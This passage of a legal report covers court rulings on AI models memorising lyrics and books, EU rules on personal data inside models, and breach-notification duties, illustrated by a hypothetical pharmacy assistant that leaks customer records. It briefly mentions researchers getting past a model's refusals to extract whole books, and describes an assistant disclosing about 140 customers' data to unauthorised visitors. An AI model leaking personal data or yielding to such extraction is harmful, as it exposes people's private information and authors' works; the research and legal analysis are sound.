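A German court took the second view on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had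 harmed the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

The Munich Regional Court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in its answer. OpenAI had relied on the copyright exception for text and data mining. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied this exception to the copying needed to assemble training data, but not to the training itself. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, since the model could still produce them recognisably.

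According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the accepted evidence of memorisation is that the model repeatedly gives the same or a very similar answer to simple prompts without searching online. Ruling out search is essential because a chatbot that looked up the lyrics would also give consistent answers.

According to Hogan Lovells's summary, the order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or to store them on infrastructure in Germany. If the parameters count as storage, a filter could prevent the reproduction but not the storage. The court declined to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, and OpenAI's appeal was under way when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) published *Extracting books from production language models*.

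A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court rejected a similar idea in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that Stability AI had imported into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's works. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the remaining copyright point.

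The two courts disagree less than has been reported. The Munich judges saw lyrics reproduced verbatim and inferred that the model's parameters contained them. The London judge decided the point on the basis that the model stored no copies. An English court that had seen a language model reproduce most of a novel might not start from that assumption.

In June 2025, the American judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled, with limitations, that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both judges remarked that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output legally relevant copies of their works. Those remarks concerned only the evidence in the two cases, so later claimants could still submit extractions. Ahmed and colleagues expect courts to consider how easily a user can obtain the text. GEMA needed only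 simple questions, while the researchers had to get past refusals to extract whole books from Claude.

The judge in *Bartz* did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of pirated books for a permanent library, and Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The settlement requires it to destroy the pirated files but does not require it to retrain or delete its models.

### Personal data

Under European data-protection law, if the parameters of a model trained on patients' notes contain personal data, the patients' rights may extend to the model itself, including in some cases the right to have their data erased. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued that large language models store no personal data, so people can exercise those rights only over a system's inputs and outputs.

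The European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, took a less general position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. A provider can call a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that a user will obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. Authorities must decide this case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

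Those means matter for the medical model tested by Ronaghi and colleagues, which copied patients' notes when given only the details in an appointment reminder. Receptionists and relatives see such reminders, so a provider would probably struggle to call this model anonymous.

A model would not pass just because membership inference performs poorly on it, since a text that is hard to detect as training data can still be easy to extract. The Board's opinion also mentions tests for reproduced training data and for reconstruction. If a provider trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the provider to erase data or, where that is proportionate, the model itself.

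The duties are clearer after a leak from a retrieval store or a conversation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, a *personal data breach* includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. A company that only processes the data on the organisation's behalf, as a model provider often does, must inform the organisation without undue delay. A stolen weight file could trigger the same duties if the model is not anonymous.

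Mrs Patel's case is therefore urgent even before anyone knows the source of the leak. Suppose the pharmacy compares the visitor's screenshot with its records at 9 a.m. on Monday and finds that the name, drug and date all match. It then has good reason to believe that her data leaked, and must notify the authority by 9 a.m. on Thursday, though it can send missing details later. If the details in the screenshot had matched no customer, the model might have made them up, and there might be no breach to report.

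The notification should include the approximate number of people affected, where possible. Developers who blame the system prompt would probably report one person, Mrs Patel, but the retrieval log might show that the assistant had fetched lines about 140 customers for visitors who had no right to see them.
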